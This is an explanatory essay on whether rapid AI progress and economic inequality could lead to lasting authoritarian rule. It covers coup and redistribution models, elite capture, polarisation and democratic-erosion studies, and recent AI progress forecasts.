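# Rapid AI Progress, Inequality and the Risk of Permanent Authoritarian Rule

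## What the claim says and what it depends on

Authoritarian lock-in means that nobody can remove or reform an authoritarian regime for a very long time, perhaps forever. No regime has achieved this so far. Authoritarian regimes have ended when dictators died, armies defected, treasuries ran out of money or neighbours invaded. Some philosophers and AI policy researchers worry that artificial intelligence (AI) could stop several of these events from ending a regime. Economic inequality is part of this worry in two ways.

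The claim has two parts, one about inequality within a country and the other about inequality between countries. If AI advances quickly in a society where income and wealth are already very unequal, most of the gains may go to a small group, that group may use its money to gain political power, and everyone else may lose the means of taking the power back. Between countries, if AI makes one economy far larger than the rest and an authoritarian government runs that country, the government might come to control the world, with no foreign rival left to bring it down. Either could happen without the other, since a country under lasting autocracy could remain a middling power, and an autocracy could dominate the world without much inequality among its own people.

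### The terms

Under authoritarian rule, people cannot vote the government out in a fair election, and courts, opposition parties and the press cannot effectively check it. One-party states, military juntas and personal dictatorships all qualify, and so does an elected government that has made later elections too unfair to remove it. Totalitarian rule is the extreme form, in which the state also tries to direct private life and belief. In *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, Schmidt and Barrett (2023) describe "totalitarian risk" as the risk that a totalitarian government locks in its power over the long term. "Authoritarian" fits the claim better than "totalitarian" because a government can make itself impossible to remove without caring much what its subjects believe.

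The Soviet Union was terrible for a great many people, but it lasted 69 years, which is too short to count as lock-in. The claim does not require a regime to last forever, since one that lasted several centuries would be permanent for most people who lived under it. Schmidt and Barrett separate concern for the next few thousand years from concern for the next millions or billions, and they think arguments about institutions need fewer contested assumptions over the shorter span. Schmidt and Barrett also discuss a related danger, the lock-in of values, in which a very powerful AI system keeps pursuing the goals its makers first gave it. A locked-in regime might work that way, or it might be a long succession of rulers whom nobody can remove.

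The usual measure of inequality within a country is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same income, to 1, where one person has all of it. Many authors multiply it by 100 and speak of Gini points. The average income gap between two people picked at random, as a share of the mean income, is twice the Gini, so a Gini of 0.30 means an average gap of 60% of the mean. The Gini doesn't show which part of the income distribution the inequality comes from. Deep poverty at the bottom and enormous fortunes at the top can produce the same value, and the worry about AI mostly concerns the top. An income Gini also leaves out wealth, which is nearly always more unequal than income.

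Countries can be compared by total output or by output per person, and the results can differ greatly. India's total output is many times Luxembourg's, but the average Luxembourger is many times richer than the average Indian. Output per person tracks living standards, but total output matters more for the question of who could dominate whom, because it roughly tracks how many soldiers, ships and data centres a state can pay for. The match is only rough because a poor, populous country has to spend much of its output on feeding its people.

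### Three steps and two routes

For an authoritarian state to rule the world indefinitely, three things have to happen. An authoritarian regime rules a leading state; that state gains dominance over the others; its rule then lasts. Each probability is conditional on the steps before it, so the chance of the whole is a product:

P(outcome) = P(rule) × P(dominance | rule) × P(lasting | rule and dominance)

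The vertical bar means "given that", so the last term concerns how long a regime would last once it had beaten all its rivals. Such a regime might last far longer than an ordinary dictatorship, and there is no historical example to measure it by. Dominance here means what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. The part of the claim about a single country does not need the middle term, because there the regime only has to take power at home and keep it.

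A leading state can come under authoritarian rule if a democracy that already leads turns authoritarian, or if an existing autocracy overtakes the democracies. Inequality within a country mainly affects the first risk, while differences in growth between countries determine whether an autocracy can take the lead. A democracy's wide lead has a mixed effect on the total risk, because it keeps foreign autocracies behind but also makes the democracy's government far more valuable to anyone at home who might seize it.

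In *Economic inequality and the long-term future*, the main source for the argument about inequality, Schmidt and Juijn (2023) borrow the term "risk factor" from the philosopher Toby Ord. A risk factor raises the chance of a catastrophe without being the catastrophe itself, and they apply the term to climate change and conflict. A risk factor that affects several steps in the chain deserves attention because its effects multiply. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each of the three steps has a probability of 10%, which makes the probability of the whole chain 1 in 1,000. If some factor makes every step a fifth more likely, raising each to 12%, the probability of the whole chain rises by about 73%, to about 1.73 in 1,000. The proportional increase is the same whatever the starting probabilities, as long as each has room to rise by a fifth. Similarly, a reform that cut the probability of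 each step by a fifth would cut the probability of the whole chain roughly in half.

This reasoning assumes that the factor pushes every step the same way, which is uncertain for inequality. Schmidt and Juijn rely on a 2014 study by Cingano, an economist writing for the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Cingano found that a one-point drop in a country's Gini is associated with an increase of around 0.15% in yearly growth. If inequality slows growth, a very unequal country is less likely to outgrow the rest of the world. If the first and last steps become a fifth more likely and the middle one a fifth less likely, the product of the three probabilities rises by 15% instead of 73%. It is hard to say how much to rely on this offset. Cingano found that growth suffers when the bottom 40% of households fall behind, but found no harm when the very rich merely get richer, which is the pattern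 people fear from AI. Other studies find that inequality helps growth about as often as they find that it hurts.

### Where the claim comes from

The worry that technology could make dictatorship permanent predates the current AI boom. Schmidt and Barrett trace one version to the economist Bryan Caplan, who argued in 2011 that AI-driven surveillance and life extension might let dictators keep power for a very long time. Inequality entered the discussion later. When Schmidt, a philosopher at Groningen, and Juijn, then at the Dutch economics ministry, published their article, they knew of no earlier philosophical work linking economic inequality to existential risk or to longtermism, the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority.

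They ask whether today's rich countries have reason to reduce income inequality, judging only by the effects on people's wellbeing over fifty years, over 500 to 1,000 years, and over the whole human future. For the longest period, their argument rests mainly on existential risk. They argue that good public institutions, like a strong immune system, help against whatever threat arises, and that inequality tends to weaken these institutions, partly by letting the wealthy use them for their own ends. Inequality may also polarise citizens. Polarised countries are more likely to fight, at home and abroad, and conflict raises the danger from nuclear weapons, engineered pandemics and AI deployed too soon. Finally, they argue that a society has to cultivate some solidarity and cooperation to keep inequality low, and that these may be part of the wisdom it needs before it acquires very dangerous technology.

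The evidence for all this is uneven. Schmidt and Juijn cite research that found a correlation as high as 0.95, depending on the period, between income inequality and party polarisation in the US House of Representatives. But two trends that rise over the same decades will correlate strongly whatever the cause, and they concede that reverse causation or a third factor probably explains part of the relationship. They also say that they argue "somewhat speculatively" about the long term. They argue that because nobody can run an experiment on extinction, weak evidence should count for a little instead of nothing. That seems fair for judging the likely direction of the effect, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

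One could reply that a rich elite might look further ahead than voters do, since wealthy donors already fund a significant share of the research on existential risk. Schmidt and Juijn answer that such giving needs only some large fortunes, which would still exist if incomes were more equal, and that the industries best organised to capture policy, such as oil and weapons, mostly think in the short term. They add that a society that gave up its democratic and legal checks to gamble on a far-sighted elite might be unable to reverse that choice. This is the closest the article comes to an argument about lock-in. Elsewhere, they mention authoritarian governments that strengthen themselves with AI only as one example of how bad values could become entrenched.

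The article also covers only disposable income (income after taxes and transfers) within OECD countries, and only small changes from present levels. An AI boom could shift incomes by much more than that, and could shift wealth more than income. Schmidt and Juijn distinguish three measures of global inequality (countries' totals, countries' averages, and the whole world treated as one population) but leave their effects to later research. The article therefore offers some support for the part of the claim about a single country, but almost none for the part about world control.

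*AI Governance*, Allan Dafoe's chapter in *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance*, sorts the extreme risks of AI into four clusters and calls the first "Inequality, turbulence, and authoritarianism". Labour's share of income could fall, and winner-take-most job markets could erode the relative equality on which democracy depends. AI-filtered communication could polarise people and make them easier to manipulate. Shocks like these could destabilise the social order and open the way to radical alternatives, while surveillance, better lie detection and autonomous weapons could make a totalitarian state more durable. The other clusters are great-power war, the problem of controlling AI systems and powerful institutions, and the erosion of values under competition.

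Dafoe puts the arrival of authoritarian rule and its durability in the same cluster of risks, with AI contributing to both. Rivalry between countries falls mostly in the cluster on war, so the full claim combines two clusters. Dafoe uses the clusters to make extreme risks concrete and gives no probability for this one.

### What "rapid" means

Progress is rapid here if AI changes faster than a country can rewrite its tax code, retrain its workers or vote out its government. The best-known yardstick comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its "time horizon" is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a system completes half the time, and it has been doubling about every four months. METR updated the measure on 20 November 2026 with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*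 (2026) describes continued exponential gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check. It reports weaker results on work that needs judgement, such as designing evaluations, where METR's staff found none of the AI's designs useful. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, calculates that the jump from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the jump from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Earlier in November, METR had assessed how much AI was speeding up development at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and METR credits AI with most of the speed-up. Outsiders cannot fully check this, because Anthropic redacted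 most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. OpenAI's own estimate, in *Research acceleration*, is that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, takes such company data as a sign that AI manages far shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark trends suggest.

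Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do, range over more than two decades, partly because forecasters define it differently. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel in April and May 2026, the median date was 2050 for AI that outperforms top-tenth experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. The *State of AI Report* published in October predicts AGI in 2027 but never defines it, as Lee (2026) complains in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. Many individual forecasts have moved closer within the year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, spoke of five to ten years in December 2025 and now speaks of two to three, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported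 that Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder", AI that a company would give up all its human software engineers to keep, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. After METR's study of Anthropic, Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked out that superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, would follow within a year if the acceleration of AI research compounds, an extrapolation she calls naive. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of AI that fully automates AI research in 2027 somewhat below 50%. The recent record favours the shorter estimates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and AI experts had predicted slower progress than occurred, while company leaders had predicted only slightly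 faster progress. Those scores concern what AI systems can do, though, and a country's output, its wages and the strength of its government may change years after the systems do.

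## How economic inequality weakens democratic institutions

Social scientists argued that inequality endangers democracy long before AI added to the concern. The rich may overthrow a democracy that taxes them heavily, or they may leave elections alone and buy influence over whoever wins. Inequality may also divide voters so deeply that they tolerate a leader from their own side who breaks the rules. One of these dangers can reduce another, because a rich elite that can buy the laws it wants has less reason to pay for a coup.

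### Conflict over redistribution

Acemoglu and Robinson's 2006 book *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* gives the best-known theory of why the rich turn against democracy. Their model divides society into the rich, who make up a fraction d of the population and receive a share s of all income, and the poor, who are everyone else. The rich earn more than average, so s is larger than d, and a higher s means a more unequal society. The rich rule under autocracy, and the poor rule under democracy because they have more votes.

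In the model, a democratic government taxes all income at one rate, t, and divides the revenue equally among everyone. Some of the money is wasted, for instance because people work less when taxes are high. This waste, C(t), is measured as a share of national income and grows faster as the tax rises. Poor voters gain from a higher tax until the extra waste cancels the extra benefit. This happens where C′(t), the rate at which waste grows with the tax, equals (s − d)/(1 − d), where s is the rich's share of income and d is their share of the population. The fraction grows with s, so poor voters in a more unequal society choose a higher tax. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard had made much the same prediction in 1981.

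Under autocracy, the rich would rather not redistribute at all, and the poor can respond by revolting. A revolt destroys a share m of the economy and leaves the poor with the rest, 1 − m. Without revolt or redistribution, the rich take a share s of income and the poor get 1 − s. The poor therefore gain from revolt whenever s is greater than m. For example, if the fighting would destroy 60% of the economy, they gain once the rich take more than 60% of income. The rich can promise to share more, but nothing holds them to the promise once unrest dies down. Giving the poor the vote is more convincing because it is harder to take back. Inequality can therefore help to create democracy, but it also makes democracy more expensive for the rich and may tempt them to choose repression instead.

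Once a democracy exists, the rich can try to end it with a coup. A coup costs them part of their income, but afterwards they pay no redistributive tax. It pays when

cost of the coup as a share of rich people's income < [t(s − d) + dC(t)] / s

The right-hand side is the share of their income that the rich lose to redistribution. Together they pay ts in tax and would get td back if nothing were wasted, a loss of t(s − d). They also lose dC(t), their part of the waste.

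Suppose the rich are a tenth of the population and receive half of all income, and a tax at rate t wastes t²/2 of average income. The poor majority then chooses a tax rate of 0.4/0.9, or 44%. A rich person earns five times the average income, pays 2.22 times the average in tax and gets 0.35 times the average back. The net loss is about 38% of that person's income, so the rich gain from any coup that costs them less than that. If their share of all income rises to 70%, the tax rate rises to 67%, a rich person earns seven times the average, and the net loss reaches about 60%. The rich would then gain even from a coup that cost them half their income.

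Nearly all of that increase comes from the higher tax. If the tax had stayed at 44%, the share of their income that the rich lose would have risen only from 38% to 40%. The argument therefore depends heavily on poor voters responding to inequality by voting for more redistribution. It also depends on how the government spends the money. If the government could pay the transfers to the poor alone, the majority would choose a higher tax, and the rich would lose 50% of their income in the more equal society and 70% in the less equal one.

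A democracy can try to avert a coup by cutting taxes, but like the autocrats, it can't guarantee its promises, because the majority can vote the tax back up once the danger passes. Suppose a coup would cost the rich 25% of their income and a promised tax cut has an even chance of lasting. If the rich receive half of all income, the majority can prevent a coup by promising a tax of about 15% instead of 44%. If they receive 70%, they expect to lose 30% of their income even when promised no tax, which is more than a coup would cost them, so they stage one. Acemoglu and Robinson call a democracy "semiconsolidated" if it survives only by making such concessions. They cite research on El Salvador, where parties that represented the majority offered less redistribution in the 1990s because they feared a coup.

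Argentina shows what can happen when concessions fail. It gained effective universal male suffrage in 1912, but a coup overthrew its democracy in 1930. Democracy returned in 1946, fell in 1955, returned in 1973, fell in 1976 and returned again in 1983. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* predicts this kind of switching in very unequal societies. In its model, neither regime is locked in, because the inequality that tempts the rich into a coup also gives the poor a reason to rise against the regime that follows. An autocracy can last in this model if the poor pose no serious threat of revolt, if repression costs the elite little enough, or if the elite's concessions satisfy the poor. This is one reason to ask how AI affects the costs of revolt and repression.

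Acemoglu and Robinson acknowledge that their model simplifies a great deal. A successful revolt benefits every poor person, even those who stay at home, so each has a reason to let others take the risk. Real revolutionaries overcome this by rewarding the people who join. The Viet Minh, the communist-led independence movement in Vietnam, gave land to peasants who cooperated, even though its leaders favoured collective farms. Such efforts rarely last long. The rich face the same problem when they plan a coup, but there are fewer of them to organise.

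The model also assumes the rich can use the army at a price, but armies have aims of their own. Chile's president Salvador Allende raised military pay by more than equivalent civilian pay, but the army still overthrew him in 1973. Politics may also divide people by religion or ethnicity instead of income. A majority group can then tax the whole country for its own benefit, which may help its rich members as well as its poor ones. In such a country, the gap between rich and poor is a poor guide to who would support a coup.

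Acemoglu and Robinson's theory has two further limits when applied to the countries that might lead in AI. It predicts more coups where the rich own land and other assets that a government can easily tax, since owners who can move their fortunes abroad have less to fear from voters. It also treats OECD countries as fully consolidated democracies, where voters can set taxes without considering the risk of a coup. The theory therefore fits Argentina in 1930 better than the United States today. It might still apply to rich democracies if the danger comes from an elected government that gradually takes over the courts and the press. This probably costs its wealthy backers much less than a military coup would, so it becomes worthwhile at a lower level of inequality.

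### Elite capture

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue that a democracy can be stable even if an important group has no reasonable chance of winning power, which some political scientists deny. In their model, the rich never win an election, but if they are able to stage a coup, they can often get low taxes without staging one. *Our Argument*, the second chapter of their book, distinguishes de jure power, which a group gets from political institutions such as elections, from de facto power, which it has because of what it can do to others by force. The wealthy can also influence policy in a democracy in other ways, including lobbying and bribery. Elite capture happens when a small group uses such means to make public institutions serve its own interests.

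Wealth and political influence reinforce each other. Rich people and large companies pay for campaigns, lobbyists and sympathetic media, and they hire officials who leave government. In return they may get lower taxes, weaker competition law or a subsidy, which leaves them with more money to spend on influence. They have an advantage because the benefits go to a few people while the costs are spread across many. For example, a tax break that costs 100 million households $10 a year each could give a thousand families $1 million a year each. Those families can easily afford a lobbyist, while hardly any of the households will spend time opposing the tax break to save $10.

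Democratisation may not break this cycle. Acemoglu and Robinson's 2008 article *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions* models an elite that loses its formal power when everyone gets the vote. The elite then has a stronger reason to invest in lobbying, bribery or intimidation, which can offset some or even all of this loss. They call one possible result a captured democracy, in which elections continue but economic policy still favours the old elite. Schmidt and Juijn draw on this work to argue that today's inequality tends to produce more inequality later. They add that people in very unequal societies may become more tolerant of inequality, which would weaken one source of resistance.

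Acemoglu and Robinson also point out that while some people use wealth to gain political power, others seize power and use it to get rich. A country whose ruler has looted the treasury can have the same Gini coefficient as a country whose entrepreneurs built successful companies, although bad institutions caused the inequality only in the first.

The political scientist Martin Gilens made the best-known attempt to measure the influence of the affluent on US policy. He collected survey questions on 1,779 policy changes proposed from 1981 to 2002 and checked whether the government adopted each one within four years. In a 2014 analysis of these data, he and Benjamin Page found that the views of the median earner had almost no separate effect on policy once they accounted for the views of affluent Americans and organised interest groups. A proposed change had about an 18% chance of adoption if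 one in five affluent people supported it, and about a 45% chance if four in five did.

In the same data, critics J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien found only 185 proposals on which a majority of the rich and a majority of the middle class took opposite sides. The rich got their way on 53% of these and the middle class on 47%. Gilens and Page answer that getting a policy is different from having influence over it. People who get what they want only because richer people want it too have no power of their own, and they can't count on getting their way when interests diverge.

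Both sides have a point, but their dispute mostly doesn't test the worry about AI fortunes. The 53% figure makes it hard to call the United States of those years an oligarchy of the affluent. But "affluent" in these data means people at about the 90th percentile of income, a group that includes many doctors and middle managers. Ordinary surveys reach too few billionaires to show whether policy follows their wishes. The surveys also cover only proposals that pollsters chose to ask about, and a well-connected industry may get its way most often on technical rules that the public never hears about.

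Capture alone does not make a country authoritarian, since voters can still remove a government that serves the rich. It may even lower the risk of a coup. In the example above, if lobbying kept the tax at 20% in the society where the rich receive 70% of income, democracy would cost the rich only about 17% of their income, and they would refuse most of the coups that a 67% tax made attractive. The danger grows if the elite also captures the bodies that keep elections fair, such as courts, electoral commissions and broadcasters. Voters would then struggle to reverse the capture, and an elite that had gained a great deal from it would have a strong reason to stop them from trying. Several competing fortunes are probably safer for democracy than one dominant fortune of the same total size, because their owners want different policies. Importers and domestic manufacturers disagree about tariffs,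 for example, and rival companies disagree about regulations.

### Distrust and polarisation

Inequality can also damage democracy without any deliberate effort by the rich. Schmidt and Juijn cite a study by Oishi and colleagues, which found that lower-income people were less happy when inequality was higher. This was explained by a sense of unfairness and a lack of trust in other people, not by their own household income. Citizens who think the system is unfair to them may see little reason to defend it.

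*Unequal Incomes and Partisan Replacement* (Eldes, McCarty and colleagues, 2026), a working paper on US state legislatures, offers stronger evidence on polarisation than the national correlation does. It compares changes within states from 1993 to 2022. Each legislator gets one left-right score for their whole career, based on their votes in the legislature, and a national candidate questionnaire is used to put all the states on one scale. Polarisation is the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican. Because each legislator's score is fixed, this distance changes only when new legislators replace old ones.

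Polarised legislatures might also cause inequality, for instance by failing to pass laws that would reduce it. To account for this, Eldes and colleagues took each state's income distribution in 1990 and calculated how it would have changed if incomes at every level had grown at the national rate for that level. In this calculation, a state with many high earners in 1990 would become more unequal because high incomes grew fast nationwide. They used this predicted inequality to isolate changes in actual inequality that the state's own politics had not caused. The method works only if a state's inequality in 1990 affected its later politics solely through its later inequality.

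Eldes and colleagues found that a rise of 1.9 Gini points, a typical-sized change within a state, increased polarisation by 0.029 on their scale, nearly 5% of the average increase of about 0.62 over the whole period. Both parties moved away from the centre by similar amounts. The legislature moved to the right overall because the same rise in inequality added nearly three percentage points to the Republicans' share of seats. Moderate Democrats lost to Republicans, which left a smaller and more left-wing Democratic party. Arkansas had several conservative Democratic legislators in 1993, but by 2022 no Democratic legislator there was to the right of centre. The researchers suggest that rural and less educated voters had supported the Democrats for practical benefits and left when a gridlocked government stopped delivering them.

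The direction of the effect is more convincing than its size. A simple regression of polarisation on inequality, without the predicted values, gives an effect about forty times smaller and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the result depends almost entirely on using those values. Some checks support it. Next year's inequality does not predict this year's polarisation, as it might if polarisation caused inequality. The long decline of conservative Democrats in the South could have produced a similar pattern, but the estimated effect was, if anything, smaller in states with larger Black populations, which include much of the South. However, when Eldes and colleagues measured inequality two years before the outcome instead of one, the effect on polarisation was no longer statistically significant, although the shift to the right still was.

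Even if the estimate is right, inequality explains only a small part of American polarisation so far. A large AI shock could matter more. If the effect stayed proportional, a rise of ten Gini points would add about 0.15 to polarisation, a quarter of the increase since 1993. But no state has recorded a rise that large from one two-year term to the next, and nobody knows whether the effect would stay proportional that far outside the data.

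The shift to the right is also a problem for the theory of coups. Meltzer and Richard, like Acemoglu and Robinson, expect greater inequality to increase support for redistribution. If voters in unequal states elect more conservative legislatures instead, taxes may not rise, and the rich have less reason to fear democracy. State legislatures are an imperfect test, since the federal government does almost all the redistribution through taxes and benefits. Still, the result suggests that in a country like the United States, inequality threatens democracy more by dividing voters than by making the rich afraid of redistribution.

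Campaign money may partly explain the shift. In its 2010 *Citizens United* decision, the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending, which is spending by outside groups that don't coordinate with a candidate. Nearly half the states had such limits. Before the decision, inequality had no clear effect on the average ideology of legislatures in those states. Afterwards, it moved them to the right about twice as strongly as it moved legislatures in states that had never had limits. Eldes and colleagues conclude that the limits had held back the political effect of inequality. However, they assume that the effect stayed constant in the states without limits, so they could be attributing a nationwide change after 2010 to the ruling. The estimates for polarisation point in the same direction but are too imprecise to be conclusive.

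Polarised voters may forgive attacks on democracy, though none of this shows it directly. A voter whose own party's leader packs the courts with loyalists can punish him only by voting for the other party and accepting its policies. She may well do so if the parties are close together, but if they are far apart, she may decide that packed courts are the lesser evil. She may also suspect that the other side would do the same, in which case punishing her own leader would only let her opponents pack the courts instead. A leader who expects his supporters to reason like this can break more rules and still win.

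Matthew Graham and Milan Svolik tested this reasoning on American voters in an experiment published in 2020. They asked people to choose between invented candidates, some of whom supported undemocratic measures. Only a small fraction of voters put democratic principles ahead of party and policy, and fewer did so when the candidates' platforms were further apart. Polarisation among politicians therefore seems to make voters more forgiving of undemocratic candidates. It may also make legislatures less able to check a leader, because the state legislatures lost moderates, who are probably the members most willing to vote against a leader of their own party.

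### When weaker democracy increases inequality

A gridlocked legislature also can't raise the minimum wage or reform an outdated welfare system, so inequality may grow further and divide the parties even more. In *AI's Economic Peril*, Bell and Korinek (2023) describe a larger loop of this kind that begins with AI. If AI replaces workers or lowers the value of their work, inequality rises. Higher inequality weakens democracy, and a weaker democracy adopts policies that let inequality rise again. In *AI's economic peril to democracy*, Bell and Korinek (2024) list elite influence, corruption, populism and public discontent as the ways inequality damages democracy. They regard this as a separate danger from deepfakes and misinformation, and they think the loop could speed up quickly after a shock such as mass job losses.

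The total rise in inequality depends on how much each increase leads, through politics, to a further increase. If that fraction is k, an initial rise of 1 leads to a further k, then k², and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − k). A k of 0.2 makes the initial rise 25% larger, and a k of 0.5 doubles it. If k reaches 1, inequality keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it. Bell and Korinek warn of a new equilibrium with much wider income gaps and a weaker voice for ordinary citizens. A modest shock would lead to that equilibrium only if k were high, though a large enough shock could do much of the damage by itself. They don't estimate k, and the small effects in the state legislatures give no reason to think it is near 1. The same arithmetic applies to improvements, since, as Bell and Korinek also argue, reforms that strengthen democracy can reduce inequality, which strengthens democracy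 further.

Inequality has also led to more democracy in some cases. Before the Reform Act of 1832, fewer than 10% of British adults could vote. Later reforms extended the vote much further, and Acemoglu and Robinson argue that elites generally gave in to demands for the vote because they feared something worse. In their earlier work, rising inequality makes revolt more attractive, the elite extends the vote to prevent it, and the new voters choose policies that reduce inequality. Widespread anger can therefore limit Bell and Korinek's loop, but only if the angry people can still do something the elite fears.

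## What the data show about inequality and democratic decline

Since the 1990s, elected leaders have weakened democracy more often in countries with unequal incomes than in more equal ones. Studies that cover earlier decades give mixed results, and researchers still disagree about whether inequality caused the recent declines.

### Erosion since 1995

*Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) compares 92 countries from 1995 to 2020. It covers democratic erosion, in which an elected president or prime minister gradually weakens the courts, the legislature, the press and the fairness of elections. It leaves out democracies that fell to coups.

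To decide which democracies had eroded, Rau and Stokes followed a method developed by the political scientist Melis Laebens. It uses ratings from V-Dem, a Swedish project that surveys experts on each country's politics. Five ratings concern courts and legislatures, such as whether the government obeys the high court and whether it purges judges. Seven concern elections, the press and civil society, such as censorship, harassment of journalists and the independence of the election authority. A country qualifies if at least one rating in each group has fallen significantly within five years. The bar for "significantly" is low, a 68% credibility level where many researchers would ask for 95%. But Laebens also examined each case and dropped declines that did not come from a leader's power grab. Rau and Stokes found 23 periods of erosion, lasting nine years on average, in 22 countries, including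 Hungary, India, Turkey, Brazil, South Africa and the United States.

Their main measure of inequality is the Gini coefficient of income after taxes and benefits, on a scale from 0 to 100. They estimate that a country with Sweden's 2017 Gini of 26.4 has a 4% chance of erosion in any given year. The estimate rises to 8.4% at the American level of 38.4, and to 31% for South Africa, the most unequal democracy in the data. Each extra Gini point multiplies the odds of erosion by about 1.07, so ten points nearly double them. Allowing for statistical error, the ten-point multiplier could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.7.

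These figures give the chance that a country is already in a period of erosion, which is much higher than the chance that it will enter one in a given year. About 9% of the 1,922 country-years in the data (one country in one year) were years of erosion. Erosion began 23 times in the other 1,750 or so country-years, so a healthy democracy had about a 1.3% chance of starting to erode in a given year.

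Inequality predicted erosion better than national wealth did. Output per person made no difference until Rau and Stokes controlled for the calendar year. Richer countries then looked somewhat safer, but the result was only borderline significant. They calculated that for a country with the median Gini of 34 and the median output of $16,000 per person, rising to the 75th percentile of inequality would increase the risk more than twice as much as falling to the 25th percentile of output. Old democracies were no safer than young ones, even when the United States was excluded, although age had protected democracies well against coups. The quality of a country's bureaucracy made no clear difference either. Erosion became more common over the period, which Rau and Stokes take as a sign that leaders learn from one another.

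Polarisation also predicted erosion, but inequality still predicted it after Rau and Stokes controlled for polarisation. Because inequality probably increases polarisation, this control removes part of any effect inequality has on erosion. Given one country-year with erosion and one without, their model using only polarisation and the year gives the higher risk to the one with erosion 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding the Gini raises this to 88%.

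Rau and Stokes also found more erosion where the top 1% or the top 10% had a larger share of income or wealth. This is the kind of inequality people most fear from AI. Wealth shares predicted erosion better than income shares did, and the wealth share of the top 1% predicted it best, though the differences were small.

Democratic erosion might also cause inequality, for example if a leader who controls the courts gives public contracts to friends. Rau and Stokes think this is unlikely to explain their result. Incomes became more equal under Evo Morales in Bolivia and Rafael Correa in Ecuador, who both eroded democracy from the left. Even right-wing leaders such as Viktor Orbán in Hungary and Narendra Modi in India have favoured more generous spending than rival right-wing parties. If leaders who erode democracy tend to reduce inequality, reverse causation would make the link between inequality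 and erosion look weaker than it is.

Rau and Stokes also compared each country with itself over time and found that erosion was still more likely when inequality was higher. This rules out explanations based on fixed features of a country, such as its colonial history. The comparison does not show whether the inequality or the erosion came first, and it draws no information from countries where democracy never eroded. The argument from leaders who reduced inequality addresses the question of order more directly, but it rests on a few examples.

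Democratic erosion is also far from permanent authoritarian rule. Venezuela was the only country in the data that had become an autocracy by 2020. Other leaders lost power, and their countries did not have to become more equal first. *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, an article by Rau and Stokes for the American teachers' union AFT, describes how Polish voters removed the governing party's majority in 2023, Brazilian courts resisted Jair Bolsonaro's attempt to overturn his 2022 defeat, and South Africa's ruling party forced out Jacob Zuma in 2018.

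### Coups and transitions before 2000

Christian Houle's *Inequality and Democracy* (2009) reached a similar conclusion about an earlier period, when coups were the main danger. Houle measured inequality by the share of manufacturing income that goes to owners instead of workers, and covered the years from 1960 to 2000. Democracies with more inequality were more likely to become dictatorships, but inequality had no net effect on whether dictatorships became democracies. Under a dictatorship, inequality gives the poor more reason to demand democracy and the elite more reason to resist it, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Many dictatorships also democratize for reasons unrelated to pressure from the poor.

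This gives less reason to hope that inequality will eventually undo the autocracies it helps to create. *Inequality, Economic Development, and Democratization*, a later article, argues that inequality helps middle-income autocracies to democratise but makes rich ones less likely to do so. If so, inequality would make an autocracy that had grown rich through AI less likely to democratise.

In *Inequality and Regime Change*, Haggard and Kaufman (2012) repeated Houle's analysis using the Gini coefficient and confirmed that inequality predicted the breakdown of democracy, though an index of land inequality did not. They then read the history of every regime change that two standard lists record from 1980 to 2000, to see whether the rich and the poor had been fighting over distribution.

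Haggard and Kaufman found that pressure from poorer groups over distribution played some part in 55% of the transitions to democracy on one list and 58% on another. These figures include ambiguous cases, and without them the share falls to about 30%. Many transitions happened without such pressure. In Paraguay in 1989, a general overthrew the ageing dictator Alfredo Stroessner in a palace coup while mass protest posed no serious threat. In Panama in the same year, American troops removed the government.

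The theory that the rich overthrow democracy to avoid redistribution did no better. In four of the 19 democratic breakdowns on the first list, elites acted against a government or movement that wanted to redistribute. In three, the new rulers were populists who promised more redistribution, and the other 12 involved no conflict between rich and poor. The second list fits the theory better, with elites reacting against redistribution in eight of 20 cases.

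Bolivia is one of the cases that fit. A right-wing military faction seized power in 1980 after a left-wing candidate won an election, and working-class protests forced it out two years later. In Peru, which does not fit, President Alberto Fujimori closed Congress in 1992 over the initial objections of some business groups, and in one survey almost 76% of low-income people supported his plans for a new constitution. Peru looks more like the erosion of recent decades, in which a popular leader dismantles checks on his own power. If inequality endangers democracy today, it probably does so more by causing voters to lose faith in their institutions than by frightening landowners and generals.

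### Property owners who want democracy

Rich people may also want democracy, because a dictator can take their property. Ansell and Samuels, in *Inequality and Democratisation*, build a theory on this fear. They divide society into a landed elite that governs, a rising group of industrialists and professionals, and the masses. The elite takes part of everyone else's income and provides nothing in return. If the rising group revolts and wins, it sets its own tax and spends the money on public services that it values. A revolt is worthwhile when

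p × [(a − b)Y + V] > c

where p is the chance that it succeeds, a is the share of income that the autocracy takes, b is the tax rate under the new regime, Y is the rising group's income, V is the value of the public services to that group, and c is the cost of the revolt.

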